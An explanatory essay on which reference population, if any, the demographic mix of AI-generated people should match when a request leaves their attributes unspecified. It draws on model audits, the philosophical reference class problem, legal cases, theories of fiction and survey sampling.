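# Which population should AI outputs reflect when a request does not say who to show?

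## Requests that leave the person unspecified

An underspecified request asks an AI system for a person or a group but leaves some of their characteristics open, as in "draw a doctor" or "write a story about a chief executive". The open characteristics, or attributes, may include sex, ethnicity, age, religion and caste, and the system usually has to fill in at least some of them. Many users send much the same request, so the answers together show a mix of people, such as women and men of different ages. The mix that a system produces over many runs of the same request is its default distribution. People disagree about which population, if any, that mix should resemble.

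In a small test for *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted six language models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the invented executives were women, depending on the model. The share would be 33.0% if it matched current US chief executives, 49.8% if it matched US residents, and 50% under a rule that gives each sex the same share.

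All three figures lie below 77%, so the models produced too many women on this request by any of them. The choice between the figures matters when somebody tries to correct the system. A developer might retune a model until 42% of its chief executives are women, which is women's share of all US management jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 averages. The model would still produce nine percentage points too many women compared with sitting chief executives, but eight points too few compared with residents, so matching residents would require a correction in the other direction. Someone who thinks fiction should offset a long run of male bosses might have left the original model alone. The 180 characters in the test don't show which of these standards is right.

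The chief executive is one example of a wider pattern. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that, across 106 occupations, ten language models wrote fewer male characters than either US labour statistics or people's stereotypes of the jobs would predict.

### One output and a thousand

An invented chief executive has no sex or ethnicity apart from what the text gives her, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, there is no fact that a single output could get wrong. A real person in a photograph does have an age, so a system can guess it incorrectly. Outputs about invented people can still be wrong when the request specifies an attribute, for example if a user asks for "a male computer programmer" and gets a woman. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators with that kind of prompt and, because the prompts already specified sex, scored only ethnicity,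 age and appearance.

A strong lean becomes visible quickly across many outputs, even if every single output is unobjectionable. If a system produces women and men with equal probability, an observer learns almost nothing from one run. A set of 30 runs would include at least 23 women (77%) about once in 380 attempts, and 30 women about once in a billion. With a thousand runs, the observed share would fall within about three percentage points of the true probability 19 times in 20.

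This arithmetic shows how surprising the outputs would be if the system's true rate were 50%, but not whether the rate *should* be 50%.

### Comparators and targets

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating three distributions. The observed distribution is what the system produced, such as 23 women in 30 runs. A comparator is any distribution the outputs are measured against, whether or not anyone thinks they should match it. A target distribution is a comparator that someone has adopted as the standard for a stated use. Adopting one is a decision that needs a reason, which measurement can't provide. Zheng and colleagues complain that audits of generated text and images mostly skip this step, taking a target as given and reporting the distance to it.

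Some researchers compare a model's outputs with a set of data without treating that data as a target. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the sex of invented workers with US labour statistics, but stated that they did not think models should have to match those statistics. The distinction is even clearer with ratings of popular stereotypes, which help researchers see whether a model exaggerates a common prejudice but which hardly anyone would want as a target.

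The choice of comparator is easier to miss when it is built into a score. Park and colleagues report a "bias score" from 0 to 1 that measures how far a set of images departs from a uniform distribution, in which every category gets the same share. On that score, a system that reproduced a country's census exactly would count as biased if the country's ethnic groups differed in size. That may be the right verdict for some purposes, but it depends on a choice of comparator that readers can't see from the score alone.

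### Where a default gets set

A default distribution can come from the training data, later tuning, or rewriting of the user's prompt, and a finished product may combine all three.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran of Google Research argued in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) that when a prompt leaves a detail open, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data. If most pictures with "boss" in the caption show men, "a boss addressing workers" will tend to produce a man. Developers also filter this data, which can change who appears. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the image generator built into ChatGPT, filters meant to remove sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. When OpenAI relaxed the filters, the model's bias against generating women shrank.

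A setting used during generation can then amplify a skew the model learned from its data. A language model gives each possible next word a score *z* and draws a word with probability proportional to exp(*z*/τ), where τ is the "temperature", which the operator sets. If a model at τ = 1 continues a story with "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30%, then at τ = 0.2 the same scores yield "she" with probability 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6%. So a model with a fairly mild skew can produce nearly uniform output without further training. Real stories involve many more choices than one pronoun, but Gadhia and colleagues found an effect in the expected direction. Characters in their experiment skewed female overall, and higher temperatures made female characters less likely.

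The main finding of that experiment concerns tuning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the version that comes out of each stage. They had every version write short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, stating the worker's education but not the sex, and collected 9,600 stories. A separate model then read off the sex of each character. (On stories where the sex was known in advance, it agreed 90.5% of the time.)

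Compared with the untuned model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of tuning, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so an occupation that started at 50% women would move to roughly 70%, 73% and 76%. The increase over the untuned model is well supported, but the increases between stages are less certain because the error margins of the three figures overlap considerably. The ranking of occupations persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still overwhelmingly male and secretaries and nurses still overwhelmingly female.

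The cause of the shift is unclear. The gender balance of the example answers used in the first stage does not explain a doubling of the odds, since female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. The study covers only one small model and English prompts, so other models may behave differently. Still, it shows that a default can change substantially without any visible instruction to change it.

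Prompt rewriting is the step in which a language model expands a user's short request before it reaches an image generator. Developers can use this step to deliberately change who appears in the images. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in its images tended to be white, young and female. It then tuned ChatGPT, which wrote the expanded prompts, to describe people more diversely when a request did not specify a group's make-up. The company conceded that the result might not match the population of any particular culture or region. In effect, it had adopted a target without saying which population the target was based on. Rewriting also sometimes went wrong, as when it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings.

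In tests from the spring of 2024, DALL·E 3 was inconsistent in adding diversity to prompts. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked it for "a group of rich people", and the expanded prompt began with "a diverse group" of elegantly dressed people in front of a mansion. When they asked for "rich people", the expanded prompt described a ballroom and did not mention diversity. This difference is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy, which referred to groups, but users had no way of guessing that the words "a group of" mattered. Adding "diverse" to the prompt also had a limited effect. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 images generated for the longer request showed some range of skin tones.

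Baum and Villasenor then requested "a successful person" 20 times. All 20 images showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. The expanded prompts had supplied the tailored suit and the city skyline but did not specify ethnicity, sex or age, so those must have come from the image generator. The result also shows that a system does not necessarily have a single default, since the same product leaned female across its users' requests in the early trial but entirely male on this one.

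This history should not be read as a description of current products, but the mechanism is still in use. In the newer image generators that Park and colleagues examined, a language model interprets each request under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Four generators of this kind departed further from equal shares than four with simpler text processing. That comparison alone is weak evidence because the two sets of models also differ in other ways. The researchers found stronger evidence when they removed the system prompt: gendered words became much rarer in the models' internal reading of neutral requests such as "a botanist". OpenAI had used this step to add variety, but in the later systems, instructions written to improve the pictures seem to have reduced it.

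### What a picture has to show

A sentence can mention a doctor without describing them, but a picture of the doctor will usually show a skin tone and an apparent age, even if the request specified neither. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss two ways to handle this. A system can keep the picture as vague as the words, by showing a stick figure or a person from behind, or it can return several different images that together cover the possible readings. The first approach works for a diagram but is useless for most portraits. The second is more practical, but someone still has to decide which images to include, and Hutchinson and colleagues leave that question open.

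A text can leave a character's attributes unstated, but models do this for some attributes and not others. Zheng and colleagues asked six models for stories and character sketches without mentioning any attribute. For every model, all the texts in a typical batch of 30 identified the character's gender, and none identified race, religion or sexual orientation. Gender may appear so often partly because English pronouns make it awkward, though not impossible, to conceal a character's sex. The count understates how often the texts suggest ethnicity, because the researchers counted only explicit statements and ignored names, and a reader will probably infer something about the ethnicity of a surgeon called Priya Raman.

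Which attributes need a target population depends on the medium. A portrait needs one immediately for ethnicity and age, but may never need one for religion or caste unless the system adds a headscarf or a sacred thread. A short story needs one mainly for sex, and also for whatever else the characters' names imply.

### The candidate populations

A reference population is the set of people whose make-up serves as the comparator or the target. The main proposals are these:

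- The world's population would count everyone alive, wherever the request comes from.
- The user's locality or audience would count the people of the user's own country or city, or those who will see the result.
- The incumbents, meaning the people who currently hold the role, would set the share of women among US chief executives at 33.0%.
- The population of the period depicted would apply to requests set in the past, such as a street scene in a medieval town.
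- The population of a fairer world would supply an aspirational target, a distribution taken from a society that someone judges more just than the present one.

The 50% figure comes from giving every category an equal share of the outputs, a rule that doesn't depend on any population. Another option is to set no target and leave the mix to the user or to whatever the system happens to produce.

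## Reference classes and invented people

The candidate populations differ in whom they include. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about a similar choice in predictions about real people. A person belongs to many groups, and a trait may be common in some of them and rare in others, so it is unclear which group's frequency gives the probability that this person has the trait. The English logician John Venn raised the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He later illustrated it with the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and tuberculosis patients die at different rates, so the answer depends on which group Smith is counted in.

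The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this difficulty its name, the reference class problem. It affects every use of the statistical syllogism, an argument with this form:

1. A proportion *p* of the members of class F have attribute G.
2. The individual *i* belongs to F.
3. Therefore, the probability that *i* has G is *p*.

F is the reference class. Both premises can be true for many choices of F, with a different *p* each time, and the form of the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. One more fact about Smith can move him into a class with a different death rate, whereas further true premises can't overturn the conclusion of a valid deductive argument.

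### One doctor, many classes

Suppose a patient has an appointment with a doctor and doesn't know the doctor's sex. The chance that the doctor is a woman depends on the country and the year. According to the OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category*, 2023 was the first year in which women made up over half of doctors on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share was over 70% in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, and around 25% in Japan and South Korea. The OECD's *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017) has historical figures that show the change over time.

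| Class the doctor might belong to | Share of women |
|---|---|
| OECD doctors, 1990 | 29% |
| OECD doctors, 2000 | 38% |
| OECD doctors, 2015 | 46% |
| OECD doctors, 2023 | over 50% |
| Doctors in Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania, 2023 | over 70% |
| Doctors in Japan or South Korea, 2023 | around 25% |

None of these rows gives the share for the world, since the OECD doesn't include India or China. Even the share for "OECD doctors" depends on how it is calculated. An average that counts each country once gives Latvia as much weight as the United States, so it can differ from the share among all doctors in the member countries combined.

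Specialty and age would shift the number again. The OECD's 2017 note describes women as underrepresented in surgery, so a patient about to see a surgeon should lower her estimate, though that description doesn't show by how much. Women probably make up a larger share of younger doctors, given how fast their overall share has risen. *Share of Female Practising Physicians Aged 35 or Less*, a web table that doesn't name its original source, lists 74% for Latvia and 71% for Spain in 2019.

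Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". If the appointment is in Tallinn, the patient should use the figure for Estonian doctors rather than the OECD average. This is sensible as far as it goes, because the narrower class takes account of something she knows that the broader class leaves out.

Each fact a patient learns about her doctor shrinks the reference class she can use to guess the doctor's sex, and a share estimated from few people is noisy. With 10,000 doctors and a true share near 50%, the margin of error is about one percentage point. With 25 doctors, it is about 20 points. A full description leaves a class with one member, the doctor whose sex she is trying to guess. Reichenbach's rule is to stop narrowing the class while the statistics are still reliable, but she must decide how much noise is acceptable.

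Classes can also conflict when neither is narrower than the other. Suppose the doctor trained in Estonia and practises in Tokyo. So few Estonian-trained doctors work in Japan that there may be no useful figure for them. Franklin's *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010) illustrates such conflicts with a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Many philosophers have followed Reichenbach in holding that no inference is legitimate in such a case, although Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this.

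Franklin proposes combining all the statistically relevant features, meaning those that vary with the outcome. This rules out classes based on irrelevant features, such as doctors who own blue handbags. But it doesn't provide data for the Estonian in Tokyo, whose training and workplace are both relevant.

### A problem for every theory of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the difficulty is not unique to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class, and that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it.

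On the classical interpretation, an outcome's probability is the share of equally possible cases that favour it. If the cases are "woman" and "man", the probability that the doctor is a woman is one half. Splitting the men into bearded and clean-shaven lowers it to one third. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a statement, so it varies with the evidence and the language used to describe it. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and one event can come from several set-ups, such as a hospital's rota or a country's medical schools.

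Subjectivists treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. If they require only that these beliefs be consistent with one another, they need no reference class, but they also can't advise the patient. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. Subjectivists who also require beliefs to follow known frequencies again have to choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek argues that every probability is conditional, so there is no single probability that a doctor is a woman. There is one probability given that the doctor works in Estonia and another given that the doctor works in Japan, and the two don't contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the "real" one, but Hájek concedes that the patient must still decide which one to rely on.

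### The argument in court

Courts have to settle that practical question, and lawyers have strong incentives to dispute it. In December 1991, officers at New York's JFK airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and the prosecution wanted the judge to count the heroin from those too. *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes* (Tillers 2004) stresses that the statistics that followed bore on Shonubi's sentence, not his guilt, which was already established.

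The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how the prosecution's expert estimated the amount Shonubi had smuggled before his last trip. He simulated 100,000 series of seven trips by drawing from the amounts seized from 117 Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, and concluded with 99% confidence that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on those earlier trips. Another expert objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience and that larger loads may be easier to catch, in which case the 117 seizures were a poor guide to a beginner's first trips. There was no data on earlier trips to test this.

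Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. In *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked why the court should draw conclusions about him from drug couriers and not from toll collectors. They argued that the choice needs a justification, even when it looks obvious. An appeals court threw out the sentence because the statistics were not specific evidence about Shonubi himself.

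The strength of a DNA match depends on how rare the profile is in a given population. Allen and Pardo (2007) argued in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* that nothing in nature determines which population to use, so a number for the strength of the evidence is partly arbitrary. In a Californian case from 2003, an analyst testified that about one in 250,000 unrelated Hispanic people would share the defendant's profile, and the appeal court objected that nobody knew whether the culprit was Hispanic. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, conceded that such problems are everywhere but denied that they rule out formal analysis, since experts can choose a reference class by judgement and be open about it.

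Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, tried to make that judgement more rigorous. He argued that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too broad ignores real differences, like a straight line drawn through curved data. A class that is too narrow mistakes noise for a pattern. Statisticians have criteria for balancing the two errors, such as Akaike's information criterion:

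AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. The model with the lower AIC is better. Suppose a statistician samples 100 doctors in each of two countries and finds 52 women in one and 48 in the other. Treating all 200 doctors as one class gives an AIC of 279.3, and separate classes give 280.9, so the difference between the countries doesn't justify a second class. If the samples instead contain 75 and 25 women, one class still gives 279.3, but separate classes give 228.9, so a second class is clearly justified.

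Cheng doesn't offer this as a general solution, because nobody knows how to find the single best model. He thinks a court doesn't need to find it, because each party proposes a class and the court only has to decide which of the two is better. Allen and Pardo's later chapter, *Generalizations and Reference Classes* (2021), still warns of serious pitfalls in algorithmic approaches to legal proof, but allows that such tools are more useful in some places than in others.

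Cheng's method seems a real advance for predictions when records of outcomes exist. But accuracy is not always the only consideration in choosing a class. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman argues that courts should also ask whether a class puts its members at an unfair disadvantage. A court may have good reason not to use an ethnic group as a reference class even if it is statistically relevant to a crime.

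### No true answer

The patient will find out whether her estimate was good when she meets her doctor, but nobody will ever meet the doctor in a generated picture, so there is no outcome of the kind the proposed solutions depend on. Akaike's criterion needs observed outcomes to calculate *L*, and Franklin's test of relevance needs an outcome that varies with the features. No procedure of this kind can therefore show that "doctors in Estonia" is a better class for an invented doctor than "doctors in the OECD".

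Even if an image generator treated "draw a doctor" as a request for a prediction, its outputs would not match the population. Suppose 70% of the doctors in a country are women. A system that aims to guess the next doctor's gender correctly as often as possible should answer "woman" every time, which will be right 70% of the time. Answering "woman" at random in 70% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who wants the outputs to match a population must therefore want it for a reason other than accuracy about individual doctors.

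The usual tests of algorithmic fairness don't supply that reason. They apply to decisions about real people, and even there they have a reference class problem. A risk score is calibrated within groups if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the predicted outcome. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common conclusion that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone, arguing that calibration by sex or ethnicity can't guarantee this because each person belongs to many groups. Zheng and colleagues examined 13 fairness criteria and found that none yields a target for the make-up of generated characters, because the criteria require people who already exist and, in many cases, outcomes to compare with the decisions.

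Some inferences from prediction still hold. Although the doctors are invented, the outputs are real events, so anyone can use past runs to predict the next one. The reference class is the set of runs made under the same conditions. In a pilot with a single model, Zheng and colleagues gave matched prompts in English and Chinese. Women made up 68.4% of the characters in English and 43.2% in Chinese. The definition of the class therefore has to include the language, and probably the wording and settings too.

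Choosing who to show is also ordinary prediction when the output stands in for real people. A hospital planner who asks for 500 invented staff records to test a rota wants them to resemble the real staff, and can check them against the payroll. A researcher who uses generated people in place of survey respondents can compare their answers with a real survey. In both cases the output can be accurate or inaccurate about real people, so Cheng's comparison of classes can help.

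The court cases also show that some conclusions hold whichever reference class one picks. Later analyses of the Shonubi data found that his total exceeded a 1,000-gram sentencing threshold even on the assumptions most favourable to him. Similarly, the models that made at least 77% of US chief executives women overrepresented women whichever class one picks. The choice of class affects the conclusion only when outputs are less extreme.

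For invented people, the reference class problem still leaves a choice of standard, and medicine has a close parallel. On one philosophical theory, a person is healthy if their body functions normally for their reference class, such as people of the same age and sex. Elselijn Kingma argued that choosing these classes involves values. A critic answered that the theory could allow only natural classes whose shared features don't reduce survival and reproduction below the species average. In *A note on being healthy*, Kingma (2012) replied that men die younger than women in nearly all human societies, so being male fails this test although it is as natural a class as any. Data on men's health can't settle whether to judge it against men or against everyone.

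### What a picture or a story leaves open

Another way to identify the population comes from the philosophy of art. The request itself, or the ordinary way of understanding pictures and stories, might already determine whom an output is about.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished what a picture denotes from what kind of picture it is. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington denotes one man. A picture of a unicorn denotes nothing, since there are no unicorns, but it is still a certain kind of picture, a "unicorn-picture". An illustration next to the word "eagle" in a dictionary denotes no particular eagle but applies to eagles in general.

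"Draw a doctor" can ask for either of the last two kinds. A picture for a novel shows an invented individual and denotes nobody, so no population follows from it. A picture for a leaflet headed "When to see a doctor" applies to doctors in general, like the dictionary's eagle. The relevant population then seems to be the people who hold the job, though "doctors in general" may include more than those now in practice. Even so, this doesn't determine a demographic mix, because the picture applies to each doctor once whether women are 25% or 75% of them, and a single figure can't show a proportion.

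Goodman's distinction explains why the leaflet raises more concern than the novel. A picture that denotes something can represent it *as* something else, as when a cartoonist draws a politician as a parrot. If the leaflet's doctor is a young white man, the leaflet represents doctors in general as young white men. When many leaflets do this, people can object to the outputs even if nobody can say which proportions would resolve the objection.

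Readers fill gaps in stories, and two philosophers tried to state the rules for doing so. David Lewis noted in "Truth in Fiction" (1978) that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, although Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote this. The stories put Holmes in Baker Street, which is nearer to Paddington in the real London. Lewis's first analysis considers the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, and counts a statement as true in the story if it holds in those most like our world. His second analysis replaces our world with the world as the story's community of origin openly believed it to be. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton called the corresponding rules the Reality Principle and the Mutual Belief Principle.

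A story might say that "the doctor on duty in Tallinn signed the form". By the Reality Principle, it is true in the story that most Estonian doctors are women. This doctor's sex remains open, because a world where the doctor is a woman and one where the doctor is a man can be equally like ours. Lewis said the same about the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the policeman in the Holmes stories. Real-world statistics therefore apply to the population in a story but don't determine an individual character's unspecified traits.

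The Mutual Belief Principle can also supply details about individual characters. If a community takes it for granted that surgeons are men, then an undescribed surgeon in its stories is a man. An old riddle depends on this assumption. A boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he is my son". The principle is well suited to understanding what an old story's first readers imagined, but using it to generate new characters would mean deliberately reproducing a common prejudice.

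Both principles were meant for readers who already have a text, but a system that receives "write a story about a doctor" is in the author's position. Conan Doyle made Watson a man, but he could have made Watson a woman without getting anything wrong about the world. Walton also doubted that either principle covers every case, since readers move between them without a fixed rule.

Another of Walton's ideas is more useful for pictures. He observed that some questions about a work are "silly", such as why everyone in Leonardo's *Last Supper* sits on the same side of the table. Leonardo seated them that way so that viewers could see their faces, and we can't infer anything about the dinner from it. "Why is this doctor white?" may be silly in the same way about one portrait, since a portrait has to show some skin tone, but it isn't silly about a thousand portraits that all show the same one.

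### A class for a declared use

If neither prediction nor the theory of fiction supplies a population, someone has to choose one and give reasons. Zheng and colleagues propose that the choice depend on a declared use, and they divide it into four commitments. They apply the scheme to 51,840 texts from six models, covering six roles in 12 places.

**Object and use.** The evaluator states what is being shared out, for what purpose, and what counts as one output. For Zheng and colleagues, the object is the mix of main characters over repeated runs, which shares out the possibility of appearing in a role in the named society rather than access to the real job. They state that the purpose is to portray a contemporary public, and they count each main character as one output.

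**Whose representation counts.** The evaluator names a population, says who belongs to it, and argues that including or excluding these people matters for the declared use. Besides the populations introduced earlier, candidates include a place's citizens, speakers of a language and people exposed to the product. Zheng and colleagues accept residents for their use, and would accept current job-holders only if somebody defended reproducing the workforce as a goal. Even excellent statistics on characters in existing films would not be enough to justify a target based on them, because that target would reproduce past casting patterns.

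**Allocation.** After deciding whose representation counts, an evaluator still has to decide how much weight each person or group gets. Zheng and colleagues give every resident equal weight. If the evaluator can't defend any weighting rule, the procedure stops here without a target.

**Measurement.** The evaluator picks categories and a data source. At this step, too, the evaluator should sometimes stop. Zheng and colleagues found usable sources and categories for sex in all 12 places and for religion in 11, but for sexual orientation in only six and for ethnicity in five. Poor data is a reason to doubt the numbers, but it doesn't change which population to use.

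The separation helps show what a disagreement is about. Two people who disagree about whether 42% is a fair share of women among fictional executives may differ on the purpose of the stories or only on the census figures, and different evidence is relevant to each.

### From a mismatch to a verdict

The four commitments produce a target and a distance from it, which Zheng and colleagues are careful not to call unfairness. They measure the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

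JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If 77% of a model's US chief executives are women, the divergence from residents (49.8%) is 0.06. If all of them are, it is 0.31. The same 77% scores 0.15 when the comparator is sitting chief executives (33.0%).

Such a score measures unfairness only if two further premises hold. Premise A is that, for this kind of object, unfairness *is* the distance between the mix a model would produce in the long run and the best-justified target. People can reasonably reject this. Someone who cares mainly that no group is entirely absent would prefer a minimum share for each group, and would rank the same models differently. The premise also leaves out how often a model mentions an attribute. A model that states a character's religion in every story gets the same score as one that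 does so in one story in 50, if the mix is the same among the stories that mention religion.

Premise B is that the measured score comes close to that ideal distance. The score uses a finite number of runs in place of the long-run mix, census data in place of the public the evaluator had in mind, and the target actually constructed in place of the best defensible one. The finite number of runs matters least. When the prompts told models to state each character's ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, the average divergence from the residents' shares was between 0.508 and 0.606, depending on the model. If the models had matched those shares exactly, chance alone would have produced a divergence of at most about 0.033.

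More runs can't help with the other two substitutions. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether a single best target exists. If several are equally defensible, the more they differ, the less definite the verdict can be. The results therefore establish large mismatches with residents' shares, but calling those mismatches unfair still requires an argument about the target.

### Choosing the use to suit the verdict

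An evaluator can pick the use after seeing the results. Suppose 35% of a model's US chief executives are women. The model is two points off if its developer declares that the purpose is to reflect the workforce, but 15 points short if a critic declares that the purpose is to portray the American public. Both can fill in all four commitments. Zheng and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't prevent this or resolve a conflict between the declared use and what people do with the product. They answer that readers can contest a declaration once it is published.

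That is a weaker safeguard than the one Cheng relies on. Litigants also choose reference classes that suit them, but each faces an opponent with a rival proposal, and the court can test both against recorded outcomes. A developer that audits its own model may face no opponent, and there are no recorded outcomes to test its choice against.

Still, declaring a use constrains whoever declares it. The use should cover every role in the same product, so a developer that takes the workforce as the reference class for chief executives should also take it for nurses and cleaners. A declared use also implies claims about users that evidence can refute. For example, a company that sells bedtime stories for children can't plausibly claim that its customers want a simulation of the labour market. And an evaluator who commits to a use before generating any outputs can't tailor it to them. These checks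 greatly weaken the objection for a product with one clear purpose.

The objection is stronger for a general assistant, which serves novelists, teachers and advertisers through the same text box. Someone who types "draw a doctor" doesn't say what the picture is for, so the developer or the auditor decides for them. Even agreement on the use may not settle which population to show. Zheng and colleagues concede that the words "in the United States" don't by themselves make US residents the relevant public, so they adopt that reading as a premise, which others may reject. Every prompt in their benchmark names a place, but "draw a doctor" doesn't, so a decision to portray the contemporary public would still leave open whether that means the user's city, the user's country or the whole world.

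## Sampling frames and the defaults of trained models

Suppose a developer wants the doctors its model generates to match those of one country. The model learned from text and pictures that nobody collected to describe those doctors or any other population. Survey statisticians have long worked with data that misses part of the group they are studying, and their methods help explain how a model's default distribution can resemble no population.

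### Populations, frames and samples

The target population is the whole group that a surveyor wants to describe, such as all adults in a country. Nobody can draw names from a population directly, so the surveyor uses a sampling frame, which is a list or other source such as an electoral roll. The people drawn from the frame are the sample. Chance makes a sample differ from its frame, and a larger sample reduces that difference. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out or over-includes part of the target population, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

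When a frame leaves people out, the resulting bias is

bias = *U* × (*C* − *N*)

where *U* is the share of the target population missing from the frame, *C* is the average among the people it covers and *N* is the average among the people it misses. Suppose a frame covers 70% of people, and an attribute has a frequency of 0.2 among them and 0.6 among the rest. The true frequency is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A survey using this frame will give an answer near 0.2, and the formula gives the bias as 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.12. Interviewing a million people instead of a thousand would only bring the answer closer to 0.2.

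Coverage bias is zero if the people a sampling frame covers and the people it misses have the same average for an attribute, so the same frame can be harmless for one attribute and badly misleading for another.

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) needed records linking Americans' first names to their race. One dataset, built from mortgage applications, was 82.33% White, compared with 59.30% in the Census figures they used. They instead chose Florida's voter registration records, which covered 27.4 million people and were 63.87% White, still more than four points above the Census figure.

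### What "representative" can mean

People often say that AI outputs should be "representative", which sounds like a demand for good coverage. In *Representative Sampling*, a series of papers that began in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued nine ways in which writers used the word about samples. Five of them are common in arguments about AI. They lead to different results for a set of four pictures of doctors in Japan, where about 25% of doctors are women:

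- A miniature of the population would have one woman and three men. Audits that compare outputs with labour statistics use this meaning.
- A typical case would be a man, so all four pictures could show men.
- Coverage of the population's variety requires at least one woman and one man, and perhaps a range of ages. People who ask for "diverse" results usually want this.
- The absence of selective forces means that nobody interfered with who appears. Any four doctors would pass, including four women.
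- General acclaim is praise with no test behind it, as when a company calls its training data representative without saying of whom.

The other four meanings are a vague term that the writer will make precise later, a particular sampling method, a sample that permits good estimates, and a sample good enough for some purpose. The last is close to the use that Zheng and colleagues ask evaluators to declare.

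Two people can therefore agree that the pictures should be representative and still want incompatible sets.

### Oversampling and small sets

Surveyors often deliberately include more members of a small group than its share of the population would warrant. If a group makes up 2% of a population, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of its members, and an estimate about them will have a margin of error of around 22 percentage points. Interviewing 200 members of the group and 800 other people cuts that margin to about 7 points.

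The group now makes up 20% of the sample, ten times its true share. To describe the whole population, the surveyor gives each member of the group a weight of 0.1 (2% divided by 20%) and everyone else a weight of 1.225 (98% divided by 80%). If 60% of the group and 30% of the others speak a second language, the overall share of second-language speakers is 36% in the raw sample and 30.6%, the correct figure, after weighting.

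A developer might show a small group more often than its share for a similar reason, so that the group appears at all. But viewers can't correct for this as statisticians do. If the group makes up 20% of the people shown, viewers see 20%, and even if the developer published the weights, hardly anyone could look at a face and count it as a tenth of one. Oversampling in pictures therefore needs a justification other than survey practice.

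Part of that defence is that people usually see generated images in small sets. If a generator matches the 33% share of women among US chief executives and draws four executives independently, the chance that all four are men is 0.67⁴, or about 20%. For a group with a 5% share, 81% of such sets would include no one from that group, and a user would need 59 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one member.

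A system could also plan the four pictures together instead of drawing each one independently. If it put one woman in 68% of sets and two in the other 32%, women would still make up 33% of executives overall, and no user would see only men. Planning helps less with the 5% group, which could appear in at most one set in five without exceeding its share.

### Training data as a frame

Training data is the closest thing a trained model has to a sampling frame. Unlike an electoral roll, it was not designed to cover a particular population, so its coverage error depends on the population it is compared with. The same collection of photographs might cover American office workers well and the world's population badly.

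The units in a training set are also pictures and sentences instead of people. A surgeon with a television show may appear in thousands of captions, while a surgeon in a village clinic may appear in none. An electoral roll is supposed to list each voter once, but nothing similar limits how often a person, or a kind of person, appears on the web.

Captions can add another skew. Suppose 40 of every 100 photographs of surgeons show women, but half of those 40 are captioned "woman surgeon", while all the photographs of men are captioned "surgeon". Women then appear in 25% of the 80 photographs captioned "surgeon". A model that learns from those 80 what "surgeon" looks like will show a smaller share of women than its training data does. Filtering can also shift the mix, as it did when OpenAI's filters for sexual imagery removed pictures of women.

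### Repeating the most common value

A model doesn't necessarily reproduce the shares in its data. It could draw at random from the distribution it has learned, or always return the most common value. In an occupation where 60% of workers are women, the first method gives 60% women and the second gives 100%. Where 40% are women, the results are 40% and 0%. Always returning the most common value exaggerates every majority, even if the model has learned the true shares, but it can't turn a minority into a majority.

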